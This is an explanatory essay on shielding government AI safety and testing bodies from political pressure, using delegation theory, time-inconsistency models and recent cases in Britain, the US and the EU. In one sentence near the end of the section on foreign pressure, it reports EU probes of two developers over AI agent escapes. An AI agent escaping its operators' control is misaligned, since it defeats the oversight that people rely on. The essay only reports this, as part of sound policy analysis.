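# Insulating Government AI Safety Bodies from Short-Term Politics

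## What does it mean to insulate an AI safety body from politics?

An AI safety body is a public organisation that studies and tests advanced AI systems for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In some places it also regulates the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and within a year *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with something of the kind. Insulating such a body means putting up legal, financial and practical barriers that make it harder for politicians to steer, punish or abolish it. States have long done this for courts and central banks, and legislators have begun to raise the idea for AI. In an exchange on openparliament.ca, a Canadian member of parliament asked what reforms would "insulate our AI oversight as a country from political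 cycles", given that the post of AI minister is new and its remit may change or vanish with the next cabinet.

Suppose a government testing unit examines a new model five weeks before a general election. The testers find that the model can guide an untrained person through an attack on a hospital network. The developer plans to release the model within the month, and the technology minister has spent the campaign praising that developer's investment in the country. The minister asks the unit to hold its report until after the vote.

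In an ordinary government office, a minister's request to hold back a report more or less settles the matter, because the testers are the minister's staff. The minister can decide what they publish and when, move the head of the unit elsewhere, and cut next year's budget if the dispute worsens. An insulated body could publish anyway. Its founding law might require it to release findings within a fixed number of days, protect its head from dismissal for doing so, and guarantee its funding for several years. The minister could still criticize the report in public or ask parliament to amend the law, but both take time and attract attention. These protections apply whether or not the testers are right, so an insulated body can also publish results it has misread or enough detail to help an attacker.

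Part of this has already happened in the United States. The Hindustan Times reported in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* that in June 2026 administration officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing unit to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put a new executive order into effect. The unit kept testing but shared its results only within government. The Associated Press found in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the unit was still not publishing its research five months later. Neither account mentions a particular finding that officials wanted to bury, and people in government attributed the instruction to a dispute over how much say security officials should have in model testing. The case is therefore only partly like that of the invented minister, but it does show how little an ordinary office can do once it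 receives such an instruction.

That American unit is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and was previously called the AI Safety Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, describes itself as a research organisation within a government department (on the page that carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The European Commission (2024) placed the European Union's AI Office inside one of its own directorates-general. The office has had enforcement powers over the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

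### Who grants the authority and who uses it

Elected politicians delegate when they formally grant public authority to a body that then decides in its own name, as a parliament does when it passes a law that lets a central bank set interest rates. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, add that the receiving institution must be neither elected by voters nor directly managed by elected politicians. They exclude any office that is merely part of a larger department. The American and British AI bodies barely qualify by that standard. The AI Office is an odder case because it is an administrative part of the European Commission, which is itself one of their main examples of an unelected institution with delegated powers.

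A principal grants authority, and an agent uses it under the principal's continuing control. A minister who orders a safety test is a principal, and the departmental laboratory that runs it is an agent. (Political scientists often use "agent" more loosely, for anyone who governs with delegated powers.) Thatcher and Stone Sweet use "agency loss" for the difference between what the principal wanted and what the agent produces. In the election case, the published report would be an agency loss for the minister, but it would be what the parliament intended when it wrote the duty to publish.

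A trustee is a delegate with wide discretion to serve a stated purpose or beneficiary, even against the current wishes of those who appointed it. A central bank acts as a trustee when it raises interest rates just before an election that the government hopes to win on cheap mortgages. The beneficiary is the person or group whose interests the trustee must serve, and need not be whoever appointed the trustee. For example, a parent can appoint a trustee to manage a family fund for a child. In AI safety, the beneficiaries might include people who are too young to vote now and would live with the consequences of a model released this year.

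A mandate is the purpose and powers that a law or order gives to a body. A narrow mandate might be to "test advanced models for cyber and biological risks and publish the results." Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had clear, narrow mandates, which covered only the safety of advanced systems and included no power to regulate.

Mandate and insulation are different things, though both seem to make a body stronger. Thatcher and Stone Sweet define an agent's "zone of discretion" as the sum of the powers its principals grant minus the sum of the controls they keep for shaping or reversing what it does. A mandate sets the powers. Insulation reduces the controls, as when a law gives the head of a body a seven-year term and allows dismissal only for misconduct. A body may therefore be well insulated but have nothing important to decide, or hold drastic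 powers that a minister can direct.

Control of a body may also be divided, so that one part of government can overturn its decisions, another appoints its staff and a third pays them. CAISSI is in this position. In May 2026 the body, then called CAISI, announced that its agreements with developers reflected directives from the commerce secretary. A month later White House officials told it what not to publish, and in August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped. A law barring the commerce secretary from interfering would not have stopped the White House from doing so.

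A body's formal independence, which its statute guarantees, can differ from its actual independence, which is how freely it decides in practice. The EU's AI Act provides the formal kind. *Article 70*, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, requires the national authorities that enforce the Act in each member state to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and requires governments to give them adequate money and staff. This duty covers the national authorities, not the AI Office in Brussels. The wording cannot settle whether an official in a given capital can in fact defy a minister. In the US, the Associated Press describes CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but also reports, from two former officials, that the White House recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, which required no change in statute.

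A safety body can also have more freedom in practice than the law gives it. In November 2026 the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, a unit inside a government department, published a letter on the growing risks of AI. They wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This is blunt language for civil servants, but according to the Prime Minister's Office in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the Prime Minister had asked the institute to publish the letter, on a day when he was calling for international action on the same risks. The letter is good evidence that the institute can speak plainly when the government wants it to, but it shows little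 about what would happen to an unwelcome finding.

### From research to halting a model

AI safety bodies have very different powers, and the case for insulating them depends on which ones they have. Their possible powers, roughly from weakest to strongest, are doing research, testing models, publishing findings, setting standards, licensing developers or models, and halting a model.

Research here means work on the underlying science, such as how to measure whether a model is dangerous. Politicians seldom need to suppress research, because they can decline to fund it or fund other topics instead. Steady funding protects research from this. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press, and a guaranteed term for its director would not change its funding.

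Testers need access to the model itself, preferably before release, and money cannot buy that access. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers, who frequently provided versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the model could do without them. Britain's institute also tests under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express notes in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A tester in this position would still depend on the companies' goodwill even if it were completely protected from ministers. A legal right of access would probably improve testing more than any rule about dismissal.

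Publication is the easiest place for politicians to interfere, because one instruction can stop it while testing continues, as happened in Washington. A mandate that covers testing but not publication leaves the body unprotected where a minister is most likely to interfere. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how a model can break into a hospital network would also show others how to do it. A duty to publish therefore needs a rule on who decides what to leave out, and it gives little protection if that person is the minister.

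When a safety body works on standards, the threat to its independence comes less from sudden political orders than from developers' gradual influence over many meetings. Araujo and colleagues distinguish between developing standards, where a body drafts procedures that others may adopt, and setting them, where the result feeds into regulation. The closer a body comes to setting standards, the more a developer gains from a convenient definition or a lenient threshold. Developers also know the most about the systems, so the body can hardly exclude them. Protection from ministers therefore matters less here than conflict-of-interest rules and staff with enough expertise to disagree with developers.

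Licensing would require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine. Each refusal would cost an identifiable company money and give it a strong reason to lobby ministers. Protecting the licensing body from political instructions in individual cases would therefore be important, even if politicians kept the right to set the general criteria.

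Halting a model is the strongest function, because a single decision has the greatest effect. *Article 93*, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue, and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Britain has no comparable power. In October 2026 its AI minister told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, responded in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the government's announcement contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. Political pressure would be heaviest on decisions to halt a model, so insulation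 would matter most there. Elected politicians also have their best argument for keeping some control over these decisions, since a recall could disrupt every hospital, bank and ministry that relied on the model.

The order of the list is approximate. Publishing a finding that a flagship model is unsafe requires no coercive power, but it may hurt the model's developer far more than a minor technical standard would.

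### Three sources of pressure

People often discuss "independence" without specifying from whom. Elected officials, regulated firms and public opinion can all divert a safety body from its purpose, each in a different way.

Officials can control a safety body directly by giving orders, dismissing people and controlling budgets. In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former researcher at the developer Anthropic, to resign within days of starting, a step that some officials traced to the administration's feud with the company. Officials also told the unit to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Close ties to politicians can have a less visible effect. Until September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), one person was both the British institute's chief technology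 officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. That presumably gave the institute a hearing at the top of government, but it also meant that one of its senior figures advised the politician whom a bad finding might embarrass. Insulating a body from politics therefore also means giving up some influence. In Washington, some people argue that a closer connection to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding.

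Firms can influence a safety body through access, information and expertise. The extreme result is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public, but milder forms are more likely in a testing unit that depends on firms for access to future models. Araujo and colleagues report the criticism that the institutes' close relations with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. But firms sometimes argue for a strong body. In 2026, while White House officials were restricting CAISI, OpenAI urged the administration to preserve its power and give it more resources. A company may simply prefer a familiar technical tester to an unfamiliar security agency, so its support does not prove that the tester is lenient.

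Public opinion is the hardest of the three to see, because it usually reaches a body through politicians who want votes. After an alarming incident, people may demand a ban that the evidence does not support, and in calmer months they may resent any delay to a product they like. Public opinion also moves fast. In November 2026, Andy Burnham called the speed with which AI had grown as a political issue since he became Prime Minister that July "unbelievable". A body with protected funding and a protected head can wait out such a swing for longer than a minister can, though its staff are still exposed to the public mood.

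Protecting a body from one of these pressures can leave it more exposed to another. If Congress made CAISI fully independent of the White House and changed nothing else, the unit would still test only the models that developers chose to supply, and it would lose a politician who might have pressed a reluctant company to cooperate. Conversely, strict ministerial control can limit an industry's influence over a body, if the minister does not side with the industry.

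Pressure can also come from foreign elected officials and reach a safety body through companies. In September 2026, according to reports summarised in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's testers until the US government had tested them. British ministers said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation again, after weeks of talks with Washington and the companies. No British statute on removal or funding would have stopped this pressure. The EU may face something similar. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, and that these could escalate tensions with the US president, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

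## Why would a state limit its own future choices on AI safety?

Politicians who insulate a safety body give up control that they may later want back, so they need a reason to do it. Scholars of delegation offer four reasons. A government may be unable to keep a promise that would serve the country well. Voters may reward politicians for quick benefits and overlook later harm. The government may want to protect its policy from whoever wins the next election. Or ministers may want somebody else to take the blame for hard decisions. All four can lead to an independent body, but they require different powers and leaders, and do not apply equally well to AI.

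### Promises a government cannot keep

Time inconsistency means that the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained it with houses on a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built there, but once houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost. If the government announces that it will build no flood defences, anyone who believes it will live elsewhere. But people can see that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build there, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

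At each moment, the government in Kydland and Prescott's model weighs the whole future and picks the best action still open to it, so they say its failure is "not due to myopia". By then, however, people have already acted on their guess about what it will do, and it treats their actions as fixed. In the two-period version of the model, call people's first-period choices x₁ and the government's second-period policy π₂. A government that chooses π₂ in the second period considers only what happens from then on. The best plan would also count how people's expectations of π₂ affect x₁. Deciding late does no damage only if people's early choices do not respond to expected policy, or if changing those choices would not help society.

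For AI, x₁ might be the safety work a developer does before release, and π₂ the government's decision whether to allow the release. The argument applies if developers do more safety work when they expect the government to stop an unsafe model, and if that work reduces harm. It doesn't apply to a developer that would do the work anyway for fear of lawsuits or lost customers.

An example with invented numbers shows how the trap works. Suppose that releasing a model brings society benefits of 50, of which 20 goes to its developer. The release also causes expected harm of 30 to other people, but the developer can remove that harm by first spending 10 on safety. Society does best if the developer spends the 10 and releases the model, for a net benefit of 50 − 10 = 40.

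The government announces that it will block any model whose developer has skipped the safety work. But once a model has been built without that work, blocking it would leave society with nothing, while releasing it gives 50 − 30 = 20, so a government that cares about society's welfare allows the release. The developer foresees this and skips the work, because it earns 20 if it spends nothing on safety and only 10 if it pays for it. Society then gets 20 instead of 40.

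### A delegate stricter than society

Now suppose the government gives the decision to a delegate who dislikes harm more than society does and counts each unit of harm as w units. The delegate compares the unsafe model's benefit of 50 with a harm of 30w, and blocks the release if w is above 5/3. The developer then earns nothing by skipping the safety work and 10 by doing it, so it does the work.

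| Who decides | Developer spends nothing | Developer spends 10 on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Releases the model: developer gets 20, society 20 | Releases the model: developer gets 10, society 40 |
| Strict delegate | Blocks the model: developer gets 0, society 0 | Releases the model: developer gets 10, society 40 |

Society gains 20, counting the developer's profit, by appointing someone whose values differ from its own. Rogoff (1985) similarly argued in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that a country can do better with a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than the public does. In the AI example, the delegate never blocks anything because the developer knows how the delegate would respond. Someone who looked only at the body's record of approvals might well conclude that it was lenient or unnecessary.

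A strict delegate can leave society worse off if safety work sometimes fails. Suppose the developer spends the 10, but with probability q the work fails and the harm of 30 remains. The delegate then blocks the model, and the 10 is wasted. On average society gets 50(1 − q) − 10, or 40 − 50q. If the work fails one time in five, society gets 30, which is still better than the 20 it gets from a government that cannot commit, but this advantage disappears when q reaches 0.4. The developer, whose expected profit is 20(1 − q) − 10, keeps paying for safety until q reaches 0.5. Between those two values, the developer does everything the delegate wants, yet society is worse off than it would be with the weak government. Above 0.5, the developer stops doing safety work, and society gets nothing because the delegate would block the unsafe model.

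Nobody knows the value of q for advanced AI, but the British institute's letter about the limits of current safety techniques suggests it may not be small. In this example, a high failure rate counts against the strict delegate only because releasing the flawed model would still be worth 20. If the remaining harm were larger than the benefit, blocking the release would be right.

Rogoff concluded that the ideal central banker places a "large, but finite" weight on inflation, because a banker with an extreme weight would respond badly to big economic shocks. The AI delegate can be too strict in a similar way. Suppose successful safety work still leaves a small expected harm of 2. A delegate with a weight between 5/3 and 25 would approve the safer model and block the dangerous one. A delegate with a weight above 25 would block both, so the developer would have no reason to do any safety work.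 In this example, it is right to choose a delegate who fears AI more than the public does, but it would be a mistake to choose the person who fears it most.

A more flexible rule can reduce this drawback. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances from rules that specify in advance how the response will vary with circumstances. For AI, a law could require the delegate to block a model if the developer skipped the safety work, but to allow it if the developer did the work and the work failed. Society would then get 40 − 30q, which stays above 20 until q reaches two-thirds. But the delegate must be able to tell genuine safety work that failed from a show of safety work, and the developer knows far more about which it was.

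This argument can also apply to most existing AI safety bodies, which cannot block a release, because the threat of publication can deter developers too. If a damaging test report would cost the developer more than 10 in lost sales, the developer is better off paying for safety. But once the unsafe model exists, a minister may prefer to keep the report private if it would mainly hurt a successful local company. A developer that expects this will skip the safety work, just as it would if it expected a lenient decision on release. This is a reason to protect a body's ability to publish even when it has no other power.

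### Voters who reward relief more than preparedness

Electoral short-sightedness is a simpler problem than time inconsistency. A short-sighted government gives too little weight to harm that will arrive after the next election. If the expected harm from skipping safety work in the example were 60 instead, a government that counted all of it would block the unsafe model, because 50 − 60 is negative. The developer would know this and do the work, so the government would not need a delegate. But a government that ignored half the harm, because it would fall on its successors, would calculate 50 − 30 = 20 and release the model. It could solve the problem with a delegate who counted future harm in full, without exaggerating it.

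For catastrophic risks, time inconsistency is a rather weak reason for insulation, because a far-sighted government would refuse a model it expects to do more harm than good even without insulation. Short-sightedness is a better reason if politicians do neglect future harm because voters let them.

The best-known evidence on how voters respond to disaster preparation comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. In it, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether American voters reward the president's party for preparing for disasters or for paying for relief afterwards. They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with data on federal spending and estimates of disaster damage. Preparedness spending included flood control and emergency planning. Relief spending consisted mostly of direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost crops. For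 each county, they related changes in spending over the three years before an election to changes in the vote for the president's party, controlling for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous result there.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote for the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was close to zero. They also estimated that an extra dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle, and about $15 once they included later years and allowed for interest and wear. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

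The $15 is an average, and the next project a government funds may do less good than the ones it chose first. Healy and Malhotra also use "myopic" in a specific sense, to mean that voters reward help after a disaster but not protection before it. Voters did not care mainly about the last few months, since spending in the final year had much the same effect as spending over three years. They rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and not relief for collective purposes such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage, so they could not tell whether voters disliked preparedness or had never heard of it.

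That last possibility is important because Americans say they want prevention, according to *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), which surveyed 2,932 adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent would do the reverse. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also preferred prevention, and respondents still preferred it after reading arguments for relief. The sample was not random, and it is easy to support prevention in a questionnaire. But Gilens and colleagues also found stronger evidence in actual votes, where state and local ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

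Voters may also doubt that preparedness will work. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in flood-prone southern Malawi to choose between hypothetical parliamentary candidates with different records. Respondents rewarded efforts at relief more than efforts at preparedness, but when they learned that a policy had worked, they valued effective preparedness about as much as effective relief.

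These findings suggest different remedies for AI. If voters do not want to pay for safety, a government that wants it anyway has a reason to put the decision beyond their immediate control, which raises the question of whether it should. If voters want safety but cannot see who provides it, they need better information, and a testing body that publishes clear results would help more than one that simply ignores elections. Like flood defence, AI safety work is hard for voters to reward because its benefits are collective and nobody sees the attacks it prevents. But no one has run Healy and Malhotra's test on AI policy, and voters sometimes support prevention they can see, as with airport security after the September 11 attacks.

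Public attention is also short-lived. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern, though the two surveys asked slightly different questions. If concern about AI follows the same pattern, multi-year funding might be the most useful protection, because politicians could grant it after an incident and testers could still rely on it after public concern had faded.

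### Fear of the next government

Even a far-sighted, reliable government can lose the next election. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1990 that this gives politicians a reason to "insulate their favored agencies and programs from the future exercise of public authority", even though doing so limits their own control. Horn and Shepsle called the danger that a new coalition will change what an old one decided "coalitional drift". Gilardi (2007), in *The Same, But Different*, treats this motive as separate from the wish to make a promise credible. A body's founders may trust themselves completely and want protection only from their opponents.

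Politicians can limit future choices through ordinary procedure as well as protected appointments. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in the late 1980s that legislators write rules about whom an agency must consult and what evidence it must consider so that the agency stays close to the original bargain after those legislators have gone. A law might, for instance, require an AI regulator to consult independent security researchers before it relaxes a safety standard. That requirement would still apply if a new minister appointed a friendlier director.

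Gilardi describes a model by de Figueiredo in which politicians are most likely to insulate a policy if they hold power now but do not expect to regain it soon after losing it. Insulation takes little future control from them and a lot from their rivals. Politicians who expect to return soon would mostly be restricting themselves.

Gilardi's evidence is mixed. He compared the legal independence of regulators and central banks in 17 European countries with the risk that a government would lose office to a coalition with different preferences. Regulators were more independent where that risk was higher, as the theory predicts. Central banks showed the opposite pattern before the Maastricht Treaty, which made countries that wanted to join the euro strengthen their central banks' independence. Gilardi calls this a puzzle and does not claim to have solved it. He also compared countries at only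 one point in time, so the comparison cannot establish why any particular government acted.

Political uncertainty can weaken safety policy well before an election. Suppose, using the original numbers, that the present government really would block an unsafe model, but the developer will finish its model after the election and thinks a laxer government will be in office by then with probability p. Doing the safety work earns the developer 10 whoever wins. Skipping it earns 20 if the laxer government wins and nothing otherwise, or 20p on average, so the developer skips the work if p is above one half. The present government's firmness has no effect on a developer that expects to deal with a different government. An insulated delegate who will still be in post after the election could solve this problem.

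This motive applies equally to a government that wants models on the market quickly, which could appoint a lenient delegate for seven years and make the appointment hard to undo. Some people favour insulation because they fear lax successors, but if those successors set up the body first, insulation could protect their lenient choices instead.

### Somebody else to blame

Ministers can visibly get an AI decision wrong by allowing a model that later causes an accident or by blocking one that would have helped hospitals and made money for local firms. If an independent body decides instead, ministers can criticize it for either mistake. They therefore have a reason to delegate even if they do not believe the body will make better decisions. This reason is plausible for AI because the decisions are technical and the probabilities uncertain.

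Delegating to avoid blame tends to produce a poor kind of independence. A minister who wants mainly to avoid blame will hand unpopular decisions to the body and keep popular ones. They may also prefer a body that looks independent but still takes private advice, since that lets them influence a decision without answering for it. The body would then be less independent in practice than it is formally.

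Evidence that politicians delegate to avoid blame is hard to find, because they seldom admit to it. The Washington officials who told the American testing unit to stop publishing did nearly the opposite, since they made the White House answerable for the silence. Delegation may not deflect much blame after a disaster either, so a prime minister may gain little from saying that a regulator approved the AI system that caused one. Healy and Malhotra note that the federal government paid out more than $94.8 billion after Hurricane Katrina, yet the president's party lost heavily in the next two national elections. Many other things affected those elections, and the emergency agency was hardly insulated from the president, so the case is only suggestive.

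### If the government can take the power back

Delegation can fail to secure a promise because whoever hands over a power can usually take it back. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the temptation to break a promise rather than overcoming it. In the AI example, if the developer skips the safety work and the strict delegate blocks the model, the government can still gain 20 by dismissing the delegate and releasing the model. A developer who expects this has the same reason to skip the safety work as before the delegate was appointed.

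Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, takes the objection further. He argues that a government subject to the temptation would choose a contract for its central bank that led to the same poor outcome as deciding for itself, rather than the ideal contract. In his model, making the contract hard to change only postpones the problem unless the government is infinitely averse to changing it. He thinks his results strengthen the case for a truly independent central bank that builds its own reputation, rather than one that follows incentives set by the government.

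Driffill and Rotondi reply in *Delegation of Monetary Policy* that reversal costs can help make delegation effective. They find that when a government must bear a cost to replace its central banker, more economies can sustain zero inflation with delegation than without it. In the AI example, a government that would gain 20 by overriding the delegate will leave the decision alone if the override costs it more than 20. The cost might be a difficult vote in parliament, a public explanation or a court case.

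Delay can have the same effect, and may work especially well for AI because models go out of date quickly. If an override takes a year, and competing models reduce the benefit of the developer's model from 50 to 30 in that time, the government would gain nothing by going ahead, because the expected harm is still 30. The developer can work this out before deciding whether to pay for safety.

A state that wants this kind of commitment also has to create the body before it has a particular model to decide on. Before the developer has made its choice, the government can expect 40 from a well-protected strict delegate and 20 from deciding for itself. Once an unsafe model is finished, the government would rather appoint someone who will approve it.

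Reversal costs have two limits. First, they are fixed in advance, while the stakes may grow. A barrier that deters a government from overriding the delegate to gain 20 will not deter it if a much more valuable model offers a gain of 200. Second, the barrier protects the delegate's mistakes as well as its good decisions. When the delegate blocks a model, the government would gain 20 by overriding the decision whether the developer's honest safety work failed or the developer did no work, so a barrier high enough to prevent the harmful override in the second case also prevents the useful one in the first.

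The difficulty of reversal depends partly on the country. Gilardi uses a count of veto players, the actors who must agree before policy can change. Britain has one, and Switzerland has almost four, the most in his data. A British government with a secure majority can repeal a protective law fairly easily, so the law would mostly make reversal public and slower. Some scholars think delegation means little where one government can undo it, while others think such countries need it most because nothing else holds their policy steady.

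### Where the comparison with inflation breaks down

Time inconsistency became well known through work on inflation. In Kydland and Prescott's account, unemployment falls below its usual level only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government is therefore tempted to promise stable prices and then allow more inflation. People come to expect this, so the country gets higher inflation without lower unemployment. AI policy has a similar structure if developers base their safety work on what they expect regulators to do later. Once a model is finished, the government is also tempted to relax its requirements, because the developer has already spent the money and customers are waiting.

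But inflation is much easier to measure than harm from AI. A published price index shows within months whether a central bank has kept its promise, while an AI safety body has to estimate harm that may never have happened before. In the example, a delegate who believes the unsafe model would cause harm of 55, when the true figure is 30, will block it even without being strict. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a delegate has unusual values or has made a mistake, and the government needs to know which before it decides how much protection to give.

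AI developers also differ from the millions of people and firms that set wages and prices, none of whom can bargain with the central bank. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and they can lobby, negotiate and sell elsewhere. Suppose 12 of the developer's 20 comes from foreign sales that the delegate cannot stop. Skipping safety work now earns the developer 12 even if the delegate blocks the model at home, while paying for safety earns 10, so the developer skips the work however strict the delegate is. A small country may therefore gain very little from a strict delegate unless larger markets have one too.

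Central banks also make similar decisions repeatedly, so they can earn trust without any special commitment device. McCallum argued that a central bank can resist the temptation to inflate even when nothing forces it to. The economist Alan Blinder, whom Bilbiie cites, doubted that policymakers try to push output above its natural level. A government could likewise make a habit of refusing unsafe models. It loses 20 today by blocking one, but if developers believe it from then on, society gains an extra 20 on every later release. If similar releases continue forever, the sacrifice is worthwhile for any government that values each release at least half as much as the one before it.

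AI developers release models often, so a government would have opportunities to build such a reputation. But developers may learn little from a refusal over cyberattacks about how the same government would treat a biological risk. A minister who expects to leave office within the year also has little reason to give up 20 now for benefits a successor will enjoy.

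## How does a trustee differ from an agent?

A strict delegate can make a developer do its safety work only if the delegate disagrees with the government about how much harm matters. Most theory about delegation treats such disagreement as a danger, because people given public authority may use it for ends the giver does not share. Political scientists took this theory, called the principal-agent model, from economics and developed it in the 1980s, largely to study how the US Congress controls regulators. The model describes a departmental testing office well, but scholars disagree about whether it describes a central bank or a constitutional court. An AI safety body that sometimes has to defy its own government would have more in common with those two institutions.

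### How principals keep control

Suppose a technology minister asks a departmental testing office whether a new model could help someone break into a hospital network. The testers spend three weeks on it and report no serious risk. The minister cannot tell whether the model is safe or the testers tried only easy attacks, because checking would take expertise the minister lacks.

This hidden information does damage only if the testers and the minister want different things. The testers may hope for jobs at the developer, or worry about AI much more than the minister does. Thatcher and Stone Sweet point out that even conscientious officials drift from their principals, because they form their own view of the best policy. The way a minister runs the office can also cause drift. If the minister judges testers by the number of evaluations they finish, they will pick models that are quick to evaluate.

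Principals can limit drift in advance, by choosing the right people and writing a narrow mandate, or later, by demanding reports, cutting budgets and dismissing staff. According to Gehring (2004), in *The consequences of delegation to independent agencies*, the US Congress can supervise an agency closely, prescribe its procedures, use its control over money and appointments, or pass laws so detailed that they leave the agency little to decide. Often Congress need not do any of this, because an agent that expects punishment may adapt beforehand, so a long record without interference is poor evidence of independence. For example, a head of testing who thinks that a harsh report will cost the office a third of its budget can soften the report without the minister ever mentioning money.

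Controlling an agent also takes effort, and a minister who repeats every test has gained nothing by delegating. Principals therefore look for easier ways to get what they want, and the easiest is to appoint someone who shares their goals. Under what political scientists call the ally principle, principals choose such delegates and give them more discretion the more closely their goals align.

A variation on the earlier example, again with invented numbers, shows why. Releasing a model would bring society a benefit of 50, and the harm is equally likely to be 20 or 90, whatever the developer does. If the government has to decide without testing, it blocks the model and gets 0, because releasing it would lose 5 on average. A delegate who can discover the true harm and shares the government's values releases the model if the harm is 20 and blocks it if the harm is 90, which is worth 15 on average.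 A delegate who counts each unit of harm as more than 2.5 units blocks the model either way, so the government gets the same result as it would without delegating. A delegate who counts each unit as less than 5/9 releases the model either way and loses 5 on average, which is worse than not delegating.

Principals rarely know a delegate's values this exactly. *Delegation and discretion* models a principal who is unsure of them, and shows that the principal offers less discretion when the delegate is more likely to be untrustworthy, although tight limits also stop a trustworthy delegate from doing some useful things. However, according to *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012), officials who help states design new international organisations gain discretion even when they openly oppose what the states want.

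Appointing an ally doesn't help when the problem is the government's own later preferences. In the original example, a delegate who shared the government's values would release the finished model even though its developer had skipped the safety work. To make a promise believable, the government has to break the ally principle and appoint someone stricter than itself.

The disagreement does not have to be large. A delegate who counted every harm double would do well in both examples, blocking the model whose developer had skipped the safety work and still releasing the one with an unavoidable harm of 20.

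### Authority lent and authority transferred

Majone (2001), in *Two Logics of Delegation*, argued that governments delegate for two reasons, which call for opposite designs. When they delegate for efficiency, to save time or borrow expertise, they pick a faithful agent and keep control. When they delegate for credibility, to make other people believe a promise, they do best to pick someone whose values visibly differ from their own and leave that person alone. Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, quotes Majone's explanation that an agent who must follow the politician's directions "could not possibly enhance the commitment."

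Majone called the credibility relationship fiduciary, the legal word for managing something on another person's behalf. A government that delegates for efficiency lends its authority and can take it back at any time, whereas in a fiduciary relationship it transfers the authority more or less completely and permanently, much as an owner hands over property. For example, a minister who has lent a testing office the right to publish can withdraw it by email, but if parliament has transferred that right by law, the minister has to persuade parliament to change the law.

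Whether a government creates an agent or a trustee depends partly on whether it lacks expertise or credibility. Thatcher and Stone Sweet expect principals to choose agents when they want technical expertise in a very uncertain field, because they will want to adjust policy as they learn. The British and American testing offices fit this prediction, since their main job has been to find out what new models can do. A promise to publish unwelcome results, however, would be meant to provide credibility, which requires independence from the government. The same office may therefore need close government control for some tasks and independence for others.

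A trustee is a delegate with an almost unlimited zone of discretion, which is the powers it is granted minus the controls its principals keep. Thatcher and Stone Sweet argue that the more acute the commitment problem, the more later control principals have to give up, because using that control would defeat the purpose of delegating. Constitutional courts and independent central banks come closest to being trustees. National regulators have much less discretion, since legislatures set their budgets every year and can usually reverse their decisions by ordinary law.

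An institution can have more discretion in some parts of its work than in others. The European Court of Justice is close to a trustee when it interprets the EU's founding treaties, which governments can rarely change. When it interprets an ordinary EU law, it is more like the legislators' agent, because they can amend the law if they dislike the ruling. An institution can also be more or less independent in practice than it is formally. Germany's Federal Cartel Office, for example, became much more independent of politicians than its legal status implied. Thatcher and Stone Sweet admit that nobody has settled where on the scale an agent becomes a trustee.

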